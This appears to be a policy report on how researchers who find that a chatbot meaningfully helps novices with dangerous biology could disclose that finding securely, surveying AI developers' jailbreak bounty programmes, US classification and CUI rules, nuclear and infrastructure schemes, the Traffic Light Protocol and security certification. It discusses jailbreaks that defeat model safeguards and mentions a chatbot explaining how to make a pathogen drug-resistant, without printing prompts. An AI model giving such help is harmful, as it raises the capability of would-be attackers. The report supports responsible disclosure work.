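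The dates are weaker evidence than the hashes because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or listed the hash. An outsider who wants proof of timing needs an independent copy of the ledger from that day. The November update also lowered three of the published totals, mainly because many reported flaws had turned out to be duplicates. Their hashes were valid, but a hash cannot show that two differently worded reports describe the same flaw. The outside security firms Anthropic engaged provide better evidence that the flaws are real, having confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed.

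### How AI developers take in findings from outsiders

Many finders would go to the developer before a government, because the developer can change the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in August 2026 that finders often have no clear way to report to developers. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave could mark an answer as unsafe in Google's product, but they couldn't explain the method that had produced it, and nobody acknowledged their report. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across disciplines, so a disclosure programme is the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

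Anthropic gives researchers much more freedom to disclose cyber findings than biological ones. Under its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), researchers apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They can earn up to $35,000 for a new technique that reliably extracts detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. They may say they take part, but may not disclose any jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even one the company has fixed. The cyber programme for Fable 5 pays nothing, but anyone can report a jailbreak without such an agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing and tell other affected developers.

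Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to government pressure over Fable 5's cyber abilities, not to the severity of the risks. Some of the secrecy has a better reason, since biological instructions remain dangerous after the developer has blocked the prompt that produced them. But this does not explain why researchers are not allowed to describe a fixed jailbreak in general terms.

OpenAI's biological programme is similarly closed. OpenAI (2026) asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience, requires a non-disclosure agreement and pays up to $50,000, so a finder cannot take part anonymously. OpenAI's policy on publicly cataloguing security flaws excludes jailbreaks and refers people to "dedicated channels" without naming them. One of these may be a public safety programme that, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, accepts reports of misuse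 risks that are not security flaws. For security incidents, OpenAI takes encrypted reports but requires senders to share the information "unconditionally", which would prevent a team from limiting who reads it. OpenAI's *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* form handles only copyright complaints and requests for documentation.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and say that there is no safe way to disclose a jailbreak outside the bounty programmes. In a list of commitments from August 2025, Anthropic did give users an email address for reporting jailbreaks and other safety problems. But a finder who has only an address doesn't know who will read the message or what the company will do with it.

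The four researchers would gain little from either company's biological programme. Each programme pays for techniques that defeat safeguards on the company's own test, but the team's main finding is how much the model helps novices. Joining could also prevent them from reporting a jailbreak to the government. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that the agreements for such programmes restrict disclosure to governments indefinitely. The team should contact the government before signing, or ask for a written exception.

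## Channels for classified information

A team with dangerous transcripts might reasonably ask to use the channels that governments already trust with war plans and the names of spies. The United States government will usually refuse, because it built those channels for its own secrets and for people it has already vetted. The four researchers have not been vetted, and their transcripts are not government secrets.

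### How information becomes classified

The main rules come from the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), a presidential order better known as Executive Order 13526. It appears to be still in force, since the Code of Federal Regulations, which collects the government's standing rules, cited it in July 2026. Under the order, an official may classify new information only if four conditions hold:

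1. The official has *original classification authority*, the power to decide that something not yet secret should be.
2. The US government owns the information, produced it or had it produced, or controls it.
3. The information belongs to a listed category. The categories include weapons of mass destruction, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems that matter to national security, and scientific matters relating to national security.
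4. The official concludes that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The President, the Vice President, and agency heads and others whom the President designates have this authority, and they can delegate it to other officials in writing. Many more people classify *derivatively*, which means they copy a classified document's markings onto a new document that quotes or summarises it. A government biologist who opens the team's email may therefore write Secret memos every week without having the power to decide that the team's finding is secret.

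Classified information has three levels. It is Confidential if its disclosure could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious and Top Secret if the damage could be "exceptionally grave". Officials must leave information unclassified if they have significant doubts about whether to classify it, and must choose the lower level if they are unsure which applies. If they can't name an earlier date for declassification, they normally set it ten years ahead, or up to 25 for more sensitive material. Key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay classified for longer.

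The transcripts would easily fit one of the categories, and an official could probably describe the damage. Many of the chatbot's answers are harmless alone, but an agency can classify a compilation if the items together reveal something that none of them reveals separately. However, the transcripts don't meet the second condition. Four people at a non-profit produced them without government money, using a model that anyone can buy, and sending a copy to an agency doesn't give it control over the original. The agency can classify its own analysis of the report, but the team can still legally keep the transcripts on a laptop in its office.

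To read classified information, a person must have a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know. Agencies must establish that someone needs access before they start the clearance process, so the team can't get cleared in advance in case it finds something.

### Rooms, networks and couriers

The best-known secured rooms are built to Intelligence Community Directive 705, which covers *sensitive compartmented information*, mostly material that could expose intelligence sources and methods. The walls must keep people outside from following a conversation. An alarm protects the room when it is empty, visitors leave their phones outside, and some rooms have shielding against the faint radio signals that computers give off. An accrediting official must approve the room before it is used.

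Most classified paper doesn't need such a room. A Secret document can stay in an approved safe, or in a locked and protected room where staff can leave documents out on shelves. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2010), the rule that puts the order into practice, calls this kind of room an open storage area.

Classified messages travel on networks that agencies keep separate from the public internet. The Defense Department's SIPRNet carries information up to Secret, and JWICS carries Top Secret and compartmented material. Where this traffic crosses ordinary cables, agencies must use NSA-approved encryption. Some comes in purpose-built devices, and some combines two independent commercial layers so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the message. According to the law firm Akin's summary of a presidential memorandum, *National Security Presidential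 Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), the White House replaced earlier directives on the security of such systems in June 2026 and formally put the NSA in charge of their cybersecurity.

Senders seal classified paper and drives in two layers. The inner layer shows the classification and both addresses, while the outer one shows only the addresses, so a thief can't tell that the package holds classified material. Top Secret material must pass directly between authorised people, or travel with an approved courier service or over an approved network. Senders may use registered mail for Secret material within the United States.

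Private companies can join the system under Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A company must have a legitimate need for access and a sponsor, which can be a government agency or an already cleared company. Its senior managers need clearances, and the government examines any foreign ownership or influence. An approved company may keep classified material on site if it has suitable storage. A large AI developer with defence contracts may well have such a site and some cleared employees, but the non-profit has no contract and therefore no sponsor.

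Suppose the four researchers ask an agency to receive their transcripts this way. They can't log in to SIPRNet or buy an approved encryption device, and they could enter the secured room only with an escort, after the people inside had put away all classified material. More likely, a cleared official would meet them in an ordinary office, take an encrypted drive, check it for malicious code and copy the files onto a classified system.

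From then on the agency's copy would be well protected. But the laptop, the journey and the first conversation would have been outside the classified system, and the team's own copy would still be outside it. An official can move an outsider's file onto a classified network fairly easily but can't send back a classified reply, so the team may never learn whether the specialists thought its result was correct.

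### The 30-day decision

Section 1.3(e) of Executive Order 13526 deals with people who discover something that they think should be secret but who have no authority to classify it. It covers employees, contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees of a government agency, and works as follows:

1. Someone in one of these groups originates information that they believe requires classification.
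2. They protect it as the order and its implementing rules require, although nobody has classified it yet.
3. They promptly send it, by a method those rules allow, to the agency that works on the subject and has the authority to classify it.
4. That agency decides within 30 days whether to do so.

If one of the four researchers had done the work under a federal grant, she would have to protect the transcripts like classified information, and the agency would have 30 days to decide whether to classify them. But a grantee at a university may have no approved safe and no secure way to send the transcripts, and the clause sets no penalty for an agency that misses the deadline. Thirty days is quick for a decision about secrecy that could last for decades, but it is slow for a warning, because the model would remain on sale in the meantime.

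The agency might also conclude that it can't classify her results. A contractor's report to the government is clearly produced for the government, but a grant usually supports the scientist's own research, so it is less clear that the government owns or controls what she finds. The order also forbids agencies to classify basic scientific research unless it clearly relates to national security.

The clause does not cover a finder without any of these ties to an agency, such as the non-profit in the opening scenario, an employee of an AI company with no government contract, or most scientists abroad. They can still write to an agency, but the clause gives them no instructions for protecting the material and no deadline for an answer. The order also does not bar them from publishing. Its list of people subject to sanctions for disclosing classified information is almost the same as the list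 of people who can use section 1.3(e).

### Nuclear information and the *Progressive* case

Nuclear weapons information follows different rules. Congress created the category *Restricted Data* in 1946, and its current legal basis is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and on the use of that material to produce energy. The only exceptions are data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. Information can be Restricted Data even if no official has marked it, so people often call it "born secret".

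The Department of Energy's rules on Restricted Data, in 10 CFR Part 1045, apply to anyone who generates information that might fit the definition. New information that fits is presumed classified until the head of the department's Office of Classification decides. The rules therefore cover a physicist who works out a weapon design at home without a grant, contract or clearance.

Under the same part of the code, she must protect the document at the highest level it might need and mark it as a working paper. The Office of Classification or another authorised Department of Energy official must review it before she publishes, whatever she thinks of her own work. The department's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) explains that an older version of the rule required a review only when holders believed they might have Restricted Data, and that the department dropped this test because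 such beliefs may be unreliable.

These instructions suit a company with cleared staff better than a physicist working alone without a clearance. The Department of Energy noted in 2018 that very few private entities had access to Restricted Data. Someone without a clearance is unlikely to own storage fit for a Secret document, and the rules don't explain what to use instead. They give a postal address for questions about classification policy, and the office tries to answer within 60 days. The safest first letter would leave out the technical details and ask how to deliver them.

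Part 1045 also makes it hard for the government to classify private work formally. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may do it, personally and in writing, and the department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The announcement doesn't have to give any details, but it would still be an attention hazard, because rivals would want to know who had been working on what. It is not obvious how this procedure fits with the presumption that new nuclear information is secret from the start, since the physicist must protect her work at once but the government might never formally classify it.

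Someone who reports a hazard may also get no answer, because people with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or expand on the accuracy of suspected Restricted Data in published sources. A weapons scientist who is asked whether a design on a public website would work has to decline to comment, since confirming or correcting the design would help anyone else who reads it.

The rules could also change. In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) set Part 1045 to expire in five years unless the department extended it. The department withdrew that rule after adverse comments. A companion proposal with the same aim remains, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), so Part 1045 may still be given an expiry date.

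None of this covers the biology in the opening scenario, which doesn't involve nuclear weapons or materials. But if the four researchers had asked their chatbot how to design a nuclear weapon and it had answered correctly, the answer might have been Restricted Data as soon as it appeared on an ordinary laptop.

The main court test of the government's power over private nuclear information came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a clearance, had used public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants to piece together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish his account and sent material from the draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department replied that the article contained Restricted Data. When the magazine refused to remove it, the government sued.

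Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March 1979, although American courts very rarely stop a publication in advance. The magazine argued that everything in the article came from open sources and that readers needed it to judge official secrecy. Warren accepted that much of the information was public, but he was not convinced that all of it was, or that anyone else had put it together this way. He also saw no reason the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. In his view, wrongly blocking the article would seriously damage free speech, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear war.

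In September, while an appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out much of the same material. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November. No appeals court ever decided whether the government can keep privately generated information secret in this way.

The injunction held for about six months and failed once a second person, working independently, had published. The dispute had also drawn attention to the subject. The magazine had prompted the lawsuit by asking the department to check its facts. Showing a nuclear finding to the government may therefore end the finder's freedom to publish it, at least for a while.

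### Open research under Directive 189

Outside the nuclear field, US policy has long tended to reserve classification for information that really needs protection. In the early 1980s, officials worried that the Soviet Union was collecting useful technology from American universities. According to LSU Health Sciences Center, the presidents of several major research universities replied that classification was the best way to protect information that really needed it. President Reagan adopted much of this position in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*.

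The directive covers federally funded *fundamental research*, meaning basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It excludes proprietary research, industrial development, and industrial production. The results of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible" (White House, 1985). If national security requires control, the government's main tool is classification.

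This gives scientists a fairly clear boundary. An agency that dislikes a result from an open university project is supposed to either classify it, with the conditions that involves, or leave it alone. Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* called the directive a milestone that clearly exempted unclassified fundamental research from restraints on scientific communication. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* argued instead that the directive and the memorandum sent with it to cabinet officers contained a loophole that let the administration reassert control. Classification was only the primary mechanism, and "to the maximum extent possible" leaves room for argument. Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021, updated 2025), a guide for the university's own researchers, still uses the directive's definition of fundamental research.

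A choice between classified and open is too crude for hazardous findings. Detailed prompts that help a novice with a dangerous procedure may deserve more protection than a journal article gets, even if no official can or should classify them. The directive also relies on somebody in government noticing the problem before publication. Section 1.3(e) requires a grantee to raise the issue if she believes her results need classification, but if she doesn't believe so, the directive encourages her to publish.

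### Whether to classify a hazardous finding

If an agency has the power to classify the finding because it paid for the study under a contract, it would have good reasons to do so. Classification binds every later reader, whereas a promise from one official lasts only until that official changes jobs. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022) summarises the criminal, civil and administrative penalties that enforce it. Agencies can also withhold properly classified documents when the public requests government records under the Freedom of Information Act. Biologists with security clearances could compare the transcripts with secret intelligence about who is trying to make such a weapon, which no outside reviewer could do.

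However, the people best placed to reduce the danger often have no clearance. A company that makes DNA to order could watch for certain sequences if it knew which ones, but few of its staff are likely to be cleared, and many such companies are foreign. To share the finding with another government, an agency needs a legal basis, an instruction from the President or the consent of the agency that classified it. Sharing it with a foreign company is harder still. The AI developer might have a few cleared employees, but they may not include the engineers who would have to change the model's safeguards.

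Under an emergency exception in Executive Order 13526, an agency head can disclose classified information to people who are not normally eligible to receive it when this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The agency must tell as few people as possible, reveal as little as possible and promptly inform whoever classified the information. The exception would suit a known plot with a date much better than a case where a chatbot has made novices somewhat more capable and nobody knows whether any of them means harm.

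Classification could also shut out the finders. If the four had worked under the contract without clearances, classification would leave them holding information they weren't eligible to read. The agency would probably have to take their files or get the four cleared, and either would interrupt the research. The order forbids officials to classify information to hide mistakes, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition, but only authorised holders can use its procedure for challenging a classification. Someone who has lost access can ask for a declassification review but can't argue from the document itself.

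A foreign intelligence service could buy the model and repeat the tests, so classifying the finding would hide little from that service and leave DNA companies unprepared. Secrecy is more useful for results that an adversary can't easily reproduce, and some government results are secret from the start. In June 2026, for example, the White House ordered agencies to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of advanced AI models.

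When only a small part of a document needs protection, the order directs officials to put that part in a classified addendum whenever practicable. An agency could classify the handful of prompts that work best and publish the scores, the warning and advice for DNA companies. That would usually be better than classifying everything, provided the advice doesn't reveal what is in the addendum.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

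The British system has had three levels since 2014: OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. OFFICIAL covers most of the government's everyday work, and staff can add the marking SENSITIVE when a leak would do more harm. The people who create or handle government information are responsible for choosing its level, as Britain has no separate class of officials with original classification authority. A civil servant could therefore mark the team's report OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE on the day it arrived and restrict who may see it. This would be quick because staff can handle OFFICIAL material on ordinary, properly secured government systems, but those systems offer much less protection against a foreign intelligence service than a SECRET network. Above OFFICIAL, outsiders face much the same barrier as in the United States, since regular access to SECRET material requires vetting that they can't simply request.

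The EU has four classification levels, from lowest to highest: RESTRICTED, CONFIDENTIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, set out its current rules in 2013, and the European Commission, which includes the European AI Office, adopted similar ones in 2015. From CONFIDENTIAL upward, a reader needs a clearance. The member states do the vetting, so researchers in Lyon and Warsaw would go through different national authorities to read the same file. RESTRICTED requires only a need to know and a briefing on the rules, so it is the only EU level at which an official could show a classified reply to an unvetted finder.

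## Channels for restricted but unclassified information

Governments also restrict access to much unclassified information, such as tax returns, the alarm layouts of nuclear plants and reports of flaws in their own computers. Hazardous findings would mostly fit best at this level, because most of the people who could act on them lack security clearances. The United States has one general system for such information and several older schemes for particular dangers.

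### Controlled Unclassified Information

US agencies used to protect restricted but unclassified information in their own ways, with more than 100 different markings across the executive branch, according to the Federal Register's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2016). *Executive Order 13556* (Obama, 2010) created a single programme to replace them, under which the information is called Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI). The National Archives runs the programme and keeps a public registry of the categories that agencies may use.

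The detailed rules are in Part 2002 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The online edition, the eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)*, shows that an official can treat a document as CUI only if three conditions hold:

1. The government created the information or possesses it, or someone else created or possesses it on the government's behalf.
2. A law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to control it.
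3. The registry lists a category for it.

An official's opinion that a file is dangerous doesn't meet the second condition. Under the CUI rules, agencies can't use their general discretion or risk assessments as grounds for control, and they can't invent other restrictions for unclassified information. So a biodefence official who receives the team's transcripts can't create a "sensitive biology" marking for them. If no existing category fits, her agency must still follow the general law on the security of federal computer systems, but the CUI rules won't limit which colleagues she can forward the transcripts to.

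She might find a category indirectly. The rules allow information to be controlled if a law exempts it from disclosure, and the registry has a category for proprietary business information. But that category protects commercial interests, so a non-profit with nothing to sell may not qualify.

Most categories fall under *CUI Basic*, which has the same handling rules whatever the subject. Holders may send it by US mail or commercial carrier, preferably with tracking, and must take reasonable care that nobody overhears them discussing it. Agencies may use email, text messages, fax or voicemail if the systems meet federal standards for at least "moderate" confidentiality. Those standards reserve "high" for information whose loss would have severe or catastrophic effects, which would better describe a working method for making a pathogen. However, an agency can require more than moderate protection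 from an outside holder of CUI Basic only by agreement. Other categories are *CUI Specified*, for which the underlying law or policy has its own handling rules.

A reader of CUI needs a *lawful government purpose*, meaning any activity the government authorises. This test is looser than "need to know". If an official has checked the agency's policy and is still unsure whether to restrict distribution, they should leave the restriction off.

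These duties bind federal agencies directly, but apply to companies, universities and non-profits only through agreements such as contracts, grants and licences. If an agency has to share CUI with someone who has no such agreement, it can only tell them that the government strongly encourages them to protect the information.

When an agency sets security requirements for an outsider's computers, it must normally use NIST SP 800-171, which has about 110 requirements. For example, holders of CUI must use a second proof of identity besides a password when they log in over a network. They must also encrypt any CUI they send, unless they protect it physically. The encryption software must have passed a government validation programme, so a consumer messenger can have excellent encryption and still not qualify. The four researchers could use the document as a checklist for their laptops, but meeting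 every requirement would be a large job for a small non-profit.

The CUI rules do not cover information that a private organisation keeps in its own systems if it neither came from an agency nor was created or held for one, so they place no duty on the team for its own transcripts. If the team sends a copy to an agency, that copy may become CUI, but the original stays outside the programme. If the official then returns the file with comments, the team could hold two nearly identical documents, only one of them controlled.

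The position would probably be different if an agency had commissioned the study, because the team would then have produced the results for the government. Part 2002 also gives outsiders no rights enforceable in court, so if an agency accepted the transcripts and handled them carelessly, the team could complain but not sue under these rules.

### Four schemes for particular dangers

Separate schemes cover nuclear sites, chemical plants, critical infrastructure and dangerous pathogens. The registry lists the first three as CUI Specified, so their own handling rules take priority.

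| Scheme | What it covers | How people may send it | Who may read it | Can an outsider start a submission? | Legal state in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards Information (nuclear) | Non-public security details of nuclear sites and shipments | Tracked carrier or US mail in two envelopes; approved secure devices; email with approved encryption | People with a need to know who pass an FBI records check and a background check | There is no submission procedure, but anyone who produces the information must protect it | In force |
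| Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information | Security assessments and plans made under a federal programme for chemical facilities | Tracked mail, fax, and encrypted or password-protected email | Trained people with a need to know | No; only a facility could ask for the designation | Authority lapsed in July 2023, though the text remains in the code |
| Protected Critical Infrastructure Information | Non-public information about infrastructure security that someone volunteers | Usually a web portal | Registered and trained users | Possibly, if the subject fits | In force |
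| Select agent reports | Thefts, losses, releases and identifications of listed pathogens and toxins | Phone, email or online system, followed by a form | Programme staff and other officials who need the report | No; the duties fall on laboratories that have the material | In force |

The nuclear scheme covers private individuals most broadly. Under the eCFR's *Protection of Safeguards Information*, anyone who "produces, receives, or acquires" this information must protect it, with or without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Federal Register (2005) compared its handling to that of classified information. The eCFR requires that computers used for it share no network with unauthorised users, and that the outer envelope not indicate what is inside. A modified version of the scheme applies to less sensitive sites, such as some research reactors, but according to FindLaw,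 people who read the information protected under that version need the same FBI check.

Safeguards Information includes analyses that reveal details of a particular site and would make sabotage significantly more likely. An engineer who worked out an attack on a named reactor in her spare time might therefore produce Safeguards Information. The first page of her document would have to name the authorised person who had determined that it was Safeguards Information, but she has no authority to make that decision. The handling rules contain no procedure for an outsider to request it.

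The same rules normally require people to send Safeguards Information electronically through approved devices or encrypted email. The reports that licensees must make of physical attacks and cyber incidents are exempt because they count as "extraordinary conditions." The commission presumably wants to hear about an attack immediately, even over an unsecured phone line.

Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information, or CVI, comes from a security programme that the Department of Homeland Security started in 2007. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical-terrorism vulnerability information* (2024) lists what it covers, including a facility's assessment of its weak points and its plan to fix them. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) explains in *Safeguarding Information Designated as Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)* (2008) that information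 a facility already had for its own business doesn't count as CVI.

One procedure in that manual would suit hazardous findings well. A facility with other sensitive security information could ask the department to designate that information as CVI, and both sides had to protect it until the department decided. The facility could therefore send the information with protection before the decision was made.

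If encryption was impractical, the manual allowed a sender to email a password-protected file and send the password in a separate email, but an intruder in the recipient's mailbox would find both.

The chemical programme's authority expired on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), but the Senate never passed the bill. CISA says on its *Handling CVI* web page that it cannot enforce the programme's rules, but also that readers must protect CVI. In 2024 the agency asked to keep collecting the related paperwork. Its notice, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2024), said that the administration wanted Congress to restore the programme but saw reason to keep collecting the information even without a new law.

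Congress had not restored the programme by September 2026, when *Chemical Security*, a report by its audit office, GAO, described it as discontinued. GAO also found that CISA's chemical security staff had shrunk from 214 in fiscal year 2024 to 52 in fiscal year 2025. Anyone who still has old CVI should keep it locked up, but it is doubtful that the government could penalise a leak.

*Protected Critical Infrastructure Information*, or PCII, is the only one of the four designed for volunteers. Submitting it takes four steps, according to CISA's *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information Program* (2024):

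1. The submitter enters the information on a web portal.
2. They confirm that they are providing it voluntarily, that it isn't normally public, and that they aren't sending it to satisfy a regulation.
3. They upload any documents.
4. They press "Submit".

Protection starts when the government receives the submission and continues while CISA decides whether it qualifies (CISA, *PCII Program Fact Sheet*, 2023). If it qualifies, agencies can't release it under the Freedom of Information Act or similar state laws, and nobody can use it in civil lawsuits or for regulation (CISA, *PCII Program Frequently Asked Questions*). A water company can then report a weakness in its pumps without giving evidence to a regulator or to customers' lawyers.

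The same protection could hinder a finder who wants the government to act against an AI developer, since regulators would need to get the evidence some other way. CISA's *PCIIMS Overview* (2024) describes one unclassified system that handles submissions from receipt to destruction, so a breach might also expose many companies' weaknesses at once.

It isn't entirely clear whether someone who neither owns nor operates infrastructure can use the portal. The rule, as reproduced in LegalFix's *Requirements for protection*, covers information submitted voluntarily, "directly or indirectly", and its opening conditions don't limit submissions to owners. But CISA's *PCII Program Products Catalog* (2025) describes the certification form as being for owners and operators. An outsider would be wise to ask the programme before uploading anything.

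The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as Ebola virus. A laboratory must report a theft, loss or release immediately and follow up with a form within seven days. It must also report when it identifies a listed pathogen or toxin in a sample. Staff who work with these materials need an FBI security assessment. Federal law prevents agencies from releasing many details about the laboratories.

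These duties depend on possessing the material. Some viral genetic material counts as a select agent, but a written description of it doesn't. Registered laboratories also need approval before certain experiments, including some that would make a listed agent resistant to drugs. When a chatbot told David Relman how to make a pathogen resist treatment, it may have described work of this kind, but nobody had to report the conversation to the programme because the rules cover doing such experiments, not explaining them.

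### The Traffic Light Protocol

A finder can use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) without government permission. Computer security teams use its labels to agree on how widely recipients may share information. FIRST, an international association of these teams, maintains the protocol and published version 2.0 in 2022.

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individual people to whom the sender gives it |
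| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

The sender picks the label, and a recipient must ask the sender before sharing the information more widely than the label allows. This makes the protocol useful for a report sent in stages. The four researchers could label their first notice GREEN, their method and scores AMBER, and the prompts AMBER+STRICT.

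If the team marked the prompts RED, an official who isn't a biologist couldn't show them to a specialist without the team's permission. AMBER+STRICT could let the prompts be shared too widely in a department with tens of thousands of employees. The protocol lets senders add restrictions, so the team could specify which office may read the file.

The labels don't protect a file in transit. TLP sets no encryption standard, and a sender can attach a RED document to an ordinary email without breaking any of its rules. FIRST also recommends putting the label in the subject line, which many encrypted email systems leave readable. An observer who sees "TLP:RED" can tell which message is worth stealing. The nuclear and chemical schemes avoid this problem for paper documents by keeping markings off the outer envelope. The team can do the same for email by using a neutral subject line and putting the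 label inside the encrypted file.

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) has no legal force of its own. A recipient who ignores a label may lose the sender's trust, but the sender can't enforce the label unless a contract or other rule also applies. An official who accepts a file marked TLP:RED can't promise to keep it from a court or a valid public-records request.

### Where the four researchers' report would go

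The CUI programme wouldn't take the report, because it governs information that agencies already hold and has no channel for public submissions. The nuclear scheme doesn't apply to transcripts about biology. The chemical scheme wouldn't have covered the transcripts even before 2023, because nobody produced them for its security programme. Staff at the select agent programme would understand the biology and might want to see the study, but their reporting forms are for laboratories with missing vials or positive samples, not for chatbot transcripts.

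The PCII portal is the best of these options, though not a good one. Hospitals and public health services count as critical infrastructure, and the team could argue that a biological attack would threaten them. But PCII is for information about the security of infrastructure, and a study of how well novices plan a laboratory procedure doesn't identify a weakness in any hospital, so CISA could easily reject it. Before uploading the transcripts, the team should ask what CISA does with a submission that doesn't qualify.

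A more realistic plan is to find a willing official, agree with them on encryption and storage, and label each file under the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP). This could work well, but it depends on that official's cooperation, and the next person with something to report might have to arrange everything again.

The result would be different if the researchers had used the same method on another subject. If the chatbot had helped novices plan the sabotage of a named nuclear plant, and the transcripts contained non-public details of its defences, they might be Safeguards Information, with strict rules for every copy. A study of attacks on a city's water controls would be much more likely to qualify as Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII). If the target were a chemical plant, the plant could once have asked for protection under the rules for Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information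 (CVI), but that programme has ended.

The biological transcripts could help someone cause far more deaths than a stolen alarm layout, but only the alarm layout has a prescribed channel. The rules protect information according to its category, and Congress and the agencies created most of these categories for industries they already regulated. Information outside these categories has no prescribed channel, even if it is very dangerous.

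The government could add a CUI category without waiting for Congress, because a government-wide policy is a sufficient basis for one. Existing policies on dual-use biology don't fill this gap, because they mainly concern research that the government funds or institutions that accept its money. A new category for hazardous AI results would let an official mark the team's report and restrict who could read it. But she couldn't mark the report until she received it, and the category wouldn't cover the copy on the team's laptop unless the team signed an agreement.

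## Who verifies a channel

An official who agrees to take the four researchers' report may assure them that her agency's system is verified. She could mean that her own office checked it, that its encryption software has a certificate, that outside assessors examined the agency, or that a senior official approved the system despite its known weaknesses. These procedures cover different things, and the people who carry them out are accountable to different people.

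### Self-attestation

In *self-attestation*, an organisation checks itself and signs a statement that it meets a standard. US defence contractors do this under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's programme for checking companies that hold its unclassified information. A company compares its systems with a list of requirements and posts the result in a government database. Every year, a senior official at the company affirms that it still complies.

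GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes two levels at which companies can assess themselves. Level 1, for companies that handle only basic contract information, has 15 requirements and a self-assessment every year. Level 2, for companies that handle controlled unclassified information (CUI), has the 110 requirements of SP 800-171 and a self-assessment every three years. The company pays for the assessment and decides whether it meets the requirements. The main deterrent against lying is the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from contractors who knowingly submit false claims for payment.

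### Certification of a product

*Certification* of a product means that an assessor has found that it meets a published standard. For encryption, the main US scheme is the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. A *cryptographic module* is the part of a product that does the encrypting. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), the programme has validated more than 5,000 of them. It works as follows:

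1. The vendor hires an accredited independent laboratory and pays for the tests.
2. The laboratory checks the module against a federal standard, now FIPS 140-3, which covers matters such as approved algorithms, self-tests and the erasure of keys.
3. The CMVP reviews the laboratory's submission and decides whether to issue a certificate.
4. The certificate lasts five years, as Gervis (2025), in *What Happens on September 21, 2026?*, notes.

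The review can be slow. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, a page in a public certificate database, shows that one Intel module spent at least 341 days in the process, including 250 days waiting for its review to begin.

*FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that all remaining certificates under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, moved to a historical list on 21 September 2026. Vendors can no longer use them to support new federal purchases, but the CMVP lets agencies keep the modules in existing systems. An agency portal built in 2022 may therefore use encryption software that has no active certificate without breaking any rule.

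### Assessment of an organisation

An *assessment of an organisation* covers its computers, staff and procedures. At CMMC Level 2, a contractor can hire an accredited assessment firm, which examines it against the same 110 requirements. Under the eCFR's *CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)*, the firm also issues the certificate, which lasts three years if the contractor affirms its compliance annually. The rule, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, requires a Pentagon team to assess each assessment firm's own systems every three years and another agency to look into foreign ownership. At Level 3, for the most critical CUI, the Pentagon team assesses the contractor.

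Outside assessments are expensive. The Pentagon estimated that CMMC assessments would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. But the head of a five-person company told a House subcommittee that he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessment and any fixes, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

In late 2026 only CMMC's first phase, self-assessment, was in force. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), a July press release, announced the suspension of the second phase, which would have required outside assessments for many contracts from 10 November. The department said compliance costs were driving innovative companies out of defence work. It kept the security requirements and promised some government-led assessments. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD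 with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force had outlined several reforms by late October, but the second phase was still on hold in mid-November.

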